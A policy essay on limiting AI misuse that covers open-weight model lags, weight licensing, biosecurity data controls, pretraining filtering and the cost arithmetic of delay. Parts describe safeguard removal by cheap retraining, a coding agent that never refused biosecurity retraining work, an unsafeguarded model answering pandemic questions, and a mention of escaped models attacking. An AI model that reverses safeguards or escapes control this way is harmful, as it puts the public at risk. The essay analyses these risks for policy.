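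All these figures can also miss closed models that developers haven't released. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and starts selling access in April, and an open model matches it in October. The lag is six months from the public release but nine from the day the capability existed. If the developer never releases the model widely, it may have no public scores, and researchers will measure the lag against a weaker model.

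It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that it is, and AISI's results suggest the same. But Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, and the 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap had been growing since January 2025.

About half a year seems a reasonable estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. But it is an average of past lags, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

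### The earliest publisher sets the date

A capability becomes public when the first developer publishes a model that has it. A licence can change when that happens only if it covers the developer who would otherwise have published first.

Imagine four developers that will each reach some dangerous capability and publish the weights. Developers A, B and C need a licence, which their government refuses. Developer D works in a country that requires none.

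public date without the licence = the earliest of A, B, C and D

public date with the licence = D's date

If A would publish in month 6, B in month 9 and C in month 14, everything depends on D:

| D publishes in | Public without the licence | Public with the licence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |
| Month 10 | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Month 24 | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months |

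The licence covers three-quarters of the developers in every row, but the delay ranges from nothing to a year and a half.

The problem gets worse as more developers work outside the licence, even if most of them are cautious. If six such developers reach the capability and each has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

D's date isn't entirely independent of the others, because D may be learning from their models. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that a White House official accused Moonshot in July 2026 of "large scale distillation" of American models. Stopping distillation might slow Chinese developers down, but Uren cites an OpenAI executive and an independent researcher who doubt that it explains most of the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

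China is currently in D's position. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, so requiring a licence to publish those weights would prohibit something they aren't doing. The requirement would matter more for Meta, which planned in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. But an American licence that stopped Meta would delay only the capabilities Meta would have published before any Chinese company.

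A Chinese licence would cover the leading publishers, but it might not delay a capability for long either. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 142 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 141 about ten weeks later, a difference well within the margin of error. If China had blocked all its developers from publishing models at that level, the world would have waited ten weeks at most, assuming that OpenAI would have published anyway. (It might have felt less pressure to.)

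An agreement between the United States and China would not cover Mistral, the Paris company that *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls the nearest thing to a frontier-class open-weight developer outside the two countries. The length of any delay from the agreement would then depend on how far behind Mistral was and on what the European Union required of it.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of a particular release often argue that it adds little to what people can already do. This added danger is called marginal risk:

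marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* accepts that open models carry risks but asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only makes some people look for it elsewhere. That question is worth asking about any supply-side control. Restricting a model that is no more capable than one already on the internet usually achieves very little.

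How much risk an open-weight model adds depends on what counts as already available. A closed model with the same ability is only a partial substitute, because its developer can block requests and ban users. The first open-weight model to match its ability therefore adds real risk, and the second adds much less.

Marginal risk can also mislead when many developers each take a small step. Suppose every new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changes little, but after 15 releases the models are twice as useful:

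1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1

The NRC's aggregation rule exists because small holdings add up in this way. A regulator could avoid the problem by comparing each model with a fixed level of danger, or with what was available on a fixed date. The FRONTIER Act does something similar by not counting other AI models as an existing public source. But officials could then block a model that adds nothing to what a competitor has already published.

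### The case for requiring permission

Few of the main participants want to ban open weights altogether. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the two companies oppose such bans, though they disagree about chip exports. According to *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's chief executive calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supports mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The more serious proposal is to let developers freely publish models below some threshold of danger and require permission for those above it.

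The best argument for restricting open models before there is proof of harm is that their release cannot be undone. A government that waits for proof will get it after millions of people have the file. There are already signs that open models can do real damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could exploit the delay between a Firefox security fix becoming public and users receiving the update. For six releases, the model turned the published fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

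The evidence on biology is weaker. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a researcher who asked a Chinese open model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that it no longer refused, but not that its answer would have worked.

Opponents can reply that the licence stops only the developers who obey it, and the weakest-supplier problem makes this a strong reply today. An American licence alone would probably do little while Chinese companies publish the best open models. It would matter more if an American developer were about to publish a model that nobody else could match for a year. The United States would also be badly placed to ask other governments for restraint if it let its own companies publish anything.

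A threshold based on training compute could miss even the leading open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 17 times higher.

### The case against it

The most persuasive argument against restricting open-weight models is that they help defenders respond to cyberattacks. Uren describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open models, tried to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's escaped models. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards hindered the work because the analysis required sending them real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days.

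The best reply is that staged access could have solved the same problem if Hugging Face had already been on a list of trusted users. But a company under attack can't wait weeks for approval, and most hospitals and small firms will never be on such a list. Attackers can use an open model too, though. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

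Open models give their users privacy and independence. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending confidential records to anyone, and AISI points out that no provider can alter or withdraw it afterwards. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June, while anyone who had downloaded an open model could keep using it. This permanence makes harmless models dependable, but it also means that dangerous ones cannot be recalled.

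But users who stop relying on American companies can end up depending on Chinese ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns Europeans about this. Just Security argues from an American perspective that most governments and universities can't afford to build advanced models and will build on open ones, so they would turn to Chinese models if American developers stopped publishing theirs.

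The argument about competition is harder to separate from self-interest. *Responsibility follows control* says that more than 230 companies and organisations have signed the industry letter, which argues that open weights lower prices and keep customers from being locked into one provider. Many signatories would profit from free models, while closed developers have the opposite interest because open models undercut them. For example, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that outsiders can build many more specialised products around an open model than one company would build around its own, and that bans weaken the incentive to innovate.

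Open weights also benefit researchers. Some safety research requires a model's weights, and AISI does such research itself. A regulator could let approved laboratories study restricted weights in secure facilities, but somebody would have to choose the laboratories, and a researcher whose findings might embarrass a developer could have trouble getting access.

Supporters of a threshold can answer many of these objections by pointing out that every model below it would stay open. This answer is weak if the threshold covers most of the useful models rather than a few exceptional ones. A narrow threshold may be possible for biology, since few people need a model that can help design a pathogen. It is much harder for hacking, because programming is one of the main uses of these models, and a model that is good at finding and repairing flaws in software is also good at finding flaws to attack.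 I therefore expect that a threshold for biological danger would restrict legitimate users much less than one for hacking.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that the licensing system should include free speech protections whatever threshold officials set, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

### Where governments stand

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and advised officials to monitor the risks and prepare to act. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA weighed the possibility that other countries would use American models to strengthen their armed forces against the chance to build closer relations with allies and developing countries. It also thought that restrictions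 could have unpredictable effects on the internet.

American policy is still permissive, though officials have threatened to change it. MacCarthy attributes the exemption for open models in the White House's framework partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new trade association, and objects that Meta shouldn't escape testing just because it plans to publish a model. In July 2026, the treasury secretary said the government might sanction Chinese developers over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had imposed no sanctions by mid-October, and describes restrictions on government purchases instead. The software industry is still worried enough to lobby, and *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports on an appeal from early December.

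China's position is less settled than its companies' releases suggest. President Xi Jinping called in July for "open source and openness" but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing weights and so must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Publishing weights has brought China foreign users and goodwill, and it suits companies that don't have enough chips to serve all their customers themselves. Webster thinks hacking attacks on Chinese interests might change this policy, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely.

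In October 2026, China announced draft export controls that signalled a possible shift in its policy on open weights, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security. If the final rules cover weights, China, which has the best open models, would require a licence to publish them abroad.

The European Union's AI Act excuses open-weight developers from some paperwork unless their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce it, but they don't need anyone's approval to publish. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 is below the Act's threshold too.

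### What governments can still do

A government can ask a developer to delay publishing a model's weights instead of forbidding it. The developer might offer the model as a hosted service for several months, with safeguards and monitoring, and publish the weights once defenders have had time to use it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly argues against treating "open" and "closed" as the only choices. The developer loses some goodwill and competitive advantage, but the public still gets the model. Giving the weights only to verified users is a riskier compromise, because any one of them can leak them.

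Officials can also regulate the companies that distribute and run open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours focusing on the firms that provide access to models. Many users get an open model through a website such as Hugging Face or rent computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it. A law could require these companies to remove a model that had failed a safety test, or to check customers and block dangerous requests as developers of closed models do.

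MacCarthy compares this to laws against guns and child abuse images, which are worthwhile though some people break them. The comparison with images is better, because images, like models, are files that people can copy. But removing any copy of an image does some good, while a single remaining copy of a dangerous model may be enough for a catastrophe. Duties on hosts would probably stop careless and impulsive users, but they would do little against a group with eight chips of its own and a copy from a foreign website.

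Hedlin would rather have the United States develop safer open models of its own. These would help honest users and give them less reason to choose a Chinese model, but an attacker could still pick whichever model was most useful for the attack.

An agreement among the publishing countries would deal with the weakest supplier, and only a few would need to sign at first. In the four-developer example, bringing D under the licence would move the date to when a fifth developer catches up. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, as they already do against online fraud. He suggests making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests, which would give Chinese developers a reason to accept them. Pan and Cheng propose taxing AI products according to how much they could help someone make weapons of mass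 destruction, with trade benefits for countries that join and penalties for those that don't. A tax would make developers consider harm to other people before publishing, though it is hard to see how anyone could set the right rate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

An agreement would have to be in place before a dangerous model is published, because it couldn't recall the model afterwards. It would also need a test that both governments trusted and a way to notice a developer preparing to break the rules. Until then, a developer that intends to publish a model can reduce the danger by leaving the most hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model reveals less of it if someone removes the safeguards.

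## Training data: withholding what a model could learn

A model can't reveal something it never learned. Developers can leave hazardous data out of training, which is usually called filtering. The people who hold the data can restrict access to it, and scientists can decide not to produce or publish it.

These measures bind different people. A licence for access binds whoever holds the dataset, such as a laboratory or public database, and anyone who asks to use it. Filtering binds AI developers, including any who would otherwise publish an unfiltered model. Deciding not to produce or publish data binds scientists, mostly through their funders and journals. This is the surest measure, since data that nobody has collected can't leak, but it also withholds the data from people who would use it to make vaccines.

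Most of the debate is about biology, where the most worrying data is specialised and expensive to produce.

### How controlled access works for human genetic data

Scientists already accept restrictions on human DNA records because a person's genome can identify them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) oversees about 20 controlled-access repositories, according to the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025).

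A researcher who wants the data applies to NIH and describes the project. A Data Access Committee of NIH employees decides whether to approve it. The researcher also accepts a data use agreement, to which NIH adds terms for each dataset, including limits on what the data may be used for.

Since January 2025, researchers have also had to attest that their institution's computers meet a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore. The standard requires logs that let an institution trace who did what on its systems. Any cloud systems the researchers use must meet the standard too, and they have to delete the data when the project closes. The attestation is the weak point because the institution vouches for its own compliance.

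NIH has extended its rules on controlled genomic data to AI. *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) forbids researchers to put controlled data into public AI tools or to share generative models trained on the data, or their weights, because a model might reveal the records it was trained on. It is unusual for a restriction on data to extend to the weights of models trained on it.

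Researchers have complained that the system's committees can take months, that some decisions look arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

### Ranking biological data by danger

In 2025, more than 100 researchers called for controls on biological data that could help AI systems design weapons. They did so at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists had drawn up safety rules for their own field. Bloomfield and colleagues turned the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

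| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or escape detection | Verified users |
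| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the natural strains | Screening in advance |

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the 100 researchers endorsed this framework. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say the researchers endorsed data controls in general, which is weaker support for these particular levels.

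At the top two levels, researchers would use a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and take away only results that someone had checked. English researchers already study health records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform. For the most hazardous data, researchers also couldn't take away the weights of a model they had trained there. Existing environments weren't built to train large models, so somebody would have to pay for secure computing on that scale.

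The restrictions would cover only new data. Scientists would classify an experiment before starting it, using rules written by an independent Pathogen Data Board. A committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal. The rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, which NIH's biosafety guidelines and the new policy on DNA synthesis screening mostly leave out.

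Supporters of open science worry that restricting data will cause delays, especially in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the framework to the early days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Lifting them would help only after officials had recognised the outbreak, and vaccine researchers also need data on related viruses that laboratories collected earlier.

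Level 1 also looks broad for a framework meant to be narrow. It could cover new genome sequences of any virus that infects an animal or plant, and health agencies routinely share many of these. Levels 3 and 4 are easier to defend because they mainly cover measurements of what makes a virus dangerous.

As with open-weight models, one country without such rules could undo their effect. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that, in the long run, the framework can work only if every country with significant biological research adopts something similar.

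### Filtering what language models read

Filtering doesn't need a new regulator, and several developers already do it. In *Deep Ignorance*, one of the largest public tests, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models trained on all the text, and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

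The filter began with a list of warning terms. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a small AI classifier and removed about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Without a list of possible answers to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

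The effect also persisted when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining.

This is a large improvement on earlier safeguards but still a low barrier. The retraining used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that anyone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect that getting the text would be the harder part. The dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly hazardous dataset would take more expertise.

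Filtering did not stop models from answering well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore explain whatever the tool finds, although a person who can find the same passage needs the model less. A second technique, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's processing of harmful text and did block these answers. But no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied passages.

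For a closed model, this weakness could be useful. The developer could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a restricted library only for verified researchers.

#### Stronger filters

Later experiments suggest that filtering can be made more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was only as good with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, but the largest had 1.8 billion weights, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has nearly a thousand times as many.

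*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to be worse at predicting it. A model with one billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, a $50 attack would cost $1,000. That might discourage a curious amateur, but not a group with a budget.

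Filtering can also be used for political censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of safety techniques, warns that the same methods can remove historical facts or unwelcome opinions from a model. If a censored dataset is public, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. A law requiring filtering would be safer if it named narrow technical subjects and excluded standards like China's "core socialist values".

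### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. The developers of another, ESM3-open, left out viral proteins and the sequences of pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as dangerous. As a result, both models did worse on tasks involving viruses.

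Both models have public weights, and much of the excluded material is public too, so other people can retrain the models on it. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained Evo 2 this way and withheld some details for safety. Retraining restored part of the missing ability. The retrained model scored 0.59 on a test of predicting how a virus that was not in the added data might escape immunity. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and a specialist tool scores 0.8.

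In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of retraining carried over easily to close relatives of the added viruses, but much less to distant ones. They also found some relevant information in Evo 2 before retraining, so the filter had not removed everything. They judged the model's abilities too limited for anyone to exploit readily.

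AI agents are making this kind of retraining easier. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* how an AI engineer with no biology background largely repeated the Evo 2 result in a weekend with an AI coding agent, which never refused to help. They think the immediate danger is low because better public models already exist. But a filter on a more capable future model might fail just as easily.

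None of these studies had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison. To allow a direct comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained matching protein models with and without viral data, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

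Retraining undid nearly all of the loss from filtering, for at most about $80 of computing. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, so a filter that looks effective on average may do little against a particular virus.

### Published data and data still held back

Filtering is weak in these experiments because the attacker can get the missing data. Of the five premises behind licensing, the ones about counting and copying fail as badly for published data as for published weights, and licensing cannot get the data back.

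Data that a laboratory hasn't released is much better suited to licensing than published data. There may be only one copy, so officials know who has it and whom to hold responsible. Anyone else who wants it has to repeat the experiments, which can take specialised equipment and years of work. However, a single leak would make it as hard to control as published data.

Controlled access could also make filtering more durable. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights is less worrying if the data needed to retrain it is hard to get. The two measures therefore work better together, and developers of open models have a reason to support data controls.

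Righetti and colleagues note, however, that AI agents could build new datasets from results scattered through the appendices of scientific articles. Each article might fall below any sensible threshold, so a regulator would need something like the NRC's aggregation rule to notice the total. Such a rule would be much harder to apply to articles than to radioactive material, because nobody has to hold all the articles in one place until they assemble the dataset.

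These problems don't arise if the data is never produced. Righetti and colleagues mention Deep VZN, a US programme to look for unknown viruses, as an example of research that could spread hazardous data. Funders can decline such a project before it starts, but they have to decide without knowing what it would find, and the same findings might help the world prepare for a pandemic.

### When reasoning replaces missing data

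Withholding data achieves little if a model can predict what the data would have shown. But AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, suggests that data can be the bottleneck. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The Protein Data Bank, the public collection of protein structures it was trained on, cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. Better programming couldn't have made up for not having that collection.

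General language models have since become good at reading biological sequences. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave several of these models protein sequences as plain strings of letters. Claude Fable 5.2 named a correct protein family for 39 of 45 sampled proteins, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 7.

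A model might do well at this by remembering database entries, so the researchers also altered the sequences. When they changed a part that an enzyme needs to work, Fable 5.2 called only 3 of 58 altered enzymes active, but it called all 58 active when they made the same kind of change elsewhere. It was evidently using the sequence itself as well as its memory of the protein.

Other results are less impressive. In *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching* (2026), GPT-5, a much older model, identified only 24% of protein families without outside tools. Mungall and Joachimiak didn't compare their models with specialised software. They do cite a benchmark on ranking protein variants in which the best general model beat most tools that use only sequences but trailed the leading specialised tool.

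These models were also trained on a great deal of published biology. Their success shows that general ability can make up for a lack of specialised training, which weakens the case for filtering. It doesn't show that a model can predict the result of an experiment nobody has done.

Two of Mungall and Joachimiak's cases illustrate the difference. The strongest models classified a worm protein as active because its sequence has all the usual features of an active enzyme, but a laboratory test had found no measurable activity. They classified a plant protein as inactive, in line with its database name, although an experiment had found it active. Neither experiment establishes what the protein does in a living worm or plant, but in both cases the sequence was not enough to predict the experimental result.

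A model's general ability can make restricted data more useful. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a large general model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data, though in less fluent wording. On one protein task, the general model scored 78 and the specialised one 3. A small leaked dataset may therefore become more useful to an attacker as general models improve.

How far reasoning can replace data probably depends on the subject. A developer could hardly filter out hacking without making the model worse at programming. But someone may have to measure how easily a new variant of a virus spreads between people, because that depends on so many interactions inside the body. Bloomfield and colleagues base their higher levels on that assumption, but they acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and reproduce. If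 such models keep improving, restricting laboratory measurements will protect less.

Before restricting a dataset, regulators could test whether withholding it would limit a model's capabilities by having a secure laboratory train the same model with and without it. If the model is nearly as capable without the data, the restriction would burden scientists for little benefit. Regulators would need to repeat the test as general models improve, because newer models may no longer need data that was essential to earlier ones.

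## How much delay restriction buys, and whether it is worth the cost

Restrictions on chips, weights and data all weaken as developers learn to work without what they can't get. Falling costs are a large part of the reason. In a few years, many other people will be able to afford a capability that only the richest companies can afford today, and a restriction usually just delays this. Its value depends on how long the delay is and whether anyone uses the extra time.

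### Why old capabilities get cheaper while the best model costs more

Training a program to recognise what was in a photograph with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two reasons for such falls. The number of calculations AI chips perform per dollar about doubles every two years, and better algorithms need fewer calculations to reach the same result.

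Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model of a given quality, and a performance effect, in which anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model than before. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead and usually discover dangerous capabilities first, while everyone else catches up with what those companies could do earlier.

Leading developers also keep raising their spending. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, spending on that compute has grown about 3.5-fold a year. The cost of training the best model rises because each year's best model is more capable, even though the cost of reaching any fixed capability falls.

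### How fast the cost falls

Several older estimates of the rate roughly agree. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with two others, which work out to halving times of six months and seven and a half months.

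Some newer estimates are much faster. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, put the fall at about tenfold a year, or a halving every 3.6 months. Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a halving time of about two months. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that worries about AI escaping human control.)

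The range is wide because the data is poor. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and models soon reach top scores on any one test, so researchers can't use it to track progress for long. Ho also finds it hard to explain a tenfold yearly gain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models with broadly similar designs.

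Better training data probably explains much of the difference. Some of it comes from stronger models, whose answers are used to train other models in a process called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of the gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 may instead have come from two changes in how developers design and train models. These changes save more computation at larger scales. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one when training took 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, people training small models gain less than the average rates suggest, and a limit on chips might also slow the fall in the cost of training.

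### A formula for the delay

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs C, and that this cost halves every h months. A group with a budget of B can afford the training after:

months until affordable = h × log₂(C ÷ B)

The logarithm counts how many times the cost has to halve. If training costs $100 million today, the group has $1 million and the cost halves every eight months, the wait is:

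8 × log₂(100) ≈ 53 months

A control can make evasion more expensive, for instance by forcing the group to buy smuggled chips from middlemen. If it multiplies the group's cost by k, it adds:

extra months = h × log₂(k)

Each doubling of the cost adds eight months of delay, so a control has to make evasion eight times as expensive to add two years. The second formula doesn't include the group's budget, so the same increase delays a wealthy government and a small group equally, provided neither can afford the model yet.

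The results depend heavily on the halving time:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Halving time | Wait until $100 million becomes $1 million | Added by doubling the evader's cost | Added by raising it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 12 months | 80 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| 2.8 times (2024 study) | 8 months | 53 months | 8 months | 27 months |
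| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.6 months | 24 months | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 2 months | 13 months | 2 months | 7 months |

Faster progress shortens the original wait and also reduces the delay gained from each increase in the evader's costs. At Epoch AI's best guess of the rate of progress, a control that doubled those costs would add less than four months.

These figures are based only on the number of calculations needed, but chips also get cheaper. If better methods alone would halve the cost every eight months, and cheaper chips alone would halve it every 24 months, the two together would halve it every six months. The wait in the example would then fall from 53 months to 40.

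Distillation could shorten the delay much more. A group that saved as much compute as DistilBERT's developers did would immediately cut its costs about 33-fold, the equivalent of about 40 months of ordinary progress if costs halve every eight months. DistilBERT is tiny by today's standards, and the saving may be smaller for a dangerous capability. Still, stopping a group from collecting a strong model's answers might add more delay than a moderate rise in the price of chips.

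Besides money, the group needs suitable data and engineers who can train a large model, so an inexperienced group would probably take longer than the formula's estimate.

Published weights bypass the whole calculation, because a group that can download a model doesn't have to train one:

date the group gets the capability = the date it can afford the training, or the date somebody publishes the weights, whichever comes first

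Open models are about half a year behind closed ones at hacking. If that lag continued, the group in the example would have a suitable open model almost four years before it could afford to train its own. Making chips more expensive would only delay training that the group wouldn't need to do.

Running the downloaded model gets cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year.

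### Toner's case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to people who don't have it. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, sets out the usual argument for applying it to AI:

1. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make hugely harmful attacks much easier, such as hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new pathogen.
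3. Enough people want to do such harm that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them at present, and a single success could be catastrophic.
5. The only way to manage the danger is therefore to keep these models from spreading widely.

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts all of this argument except its conclusion. She distinguishes controlling the best models, which she calls a frontier target, from controlling a fixed capability. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs only a model good enough for that job. That level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to contain it has to watch more people every year. Because the control becomes more invasive and less effective, Toner thinks it is a mistake to try to prevent the spread indefinitely.

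She illustrates this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, governments could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. If a bomb took 25 kilograms at first and that amount halved every eight months, it would take less than a gram after ten years.

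Toner says people can often do on a gaming chip what required a world-class computing cluster a couple of years earlier. This is a fair description of running a model, but the cost of training one falls more slowly. Training the same $100 million model for $3,000, about the price of a good gaming card, would become possible in ten years if the cost halves every eight months, or in four and a half years if it halves every 3.6 months. Restriction may therefore work for longer than she implies unless somebody publishes the weights, which is where her argument is most urgent.

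If defenders always have better models than attackers, fixed capabilities may matter less than they seem to. Toner thinks this advantage will help in some cases, but the better model has to reach the people who run hospitals and power grids, and they have to act on what it finds.

#### The adaptation buffer

Toner would use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For example, they could help infrastructure companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, or expand disease monitoring.

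Developers can allow more time to prepare for a dangerous capability by holding it back for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also get better at predicting the capability, so that preparation starts sooner. For example, companies run trials to measure how much their models help people with the steps involved in making a biological weapon.

Toner doesn't promise this will work. The buffer could be too short, or several new threats could arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

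#### The exemption for AI takeover

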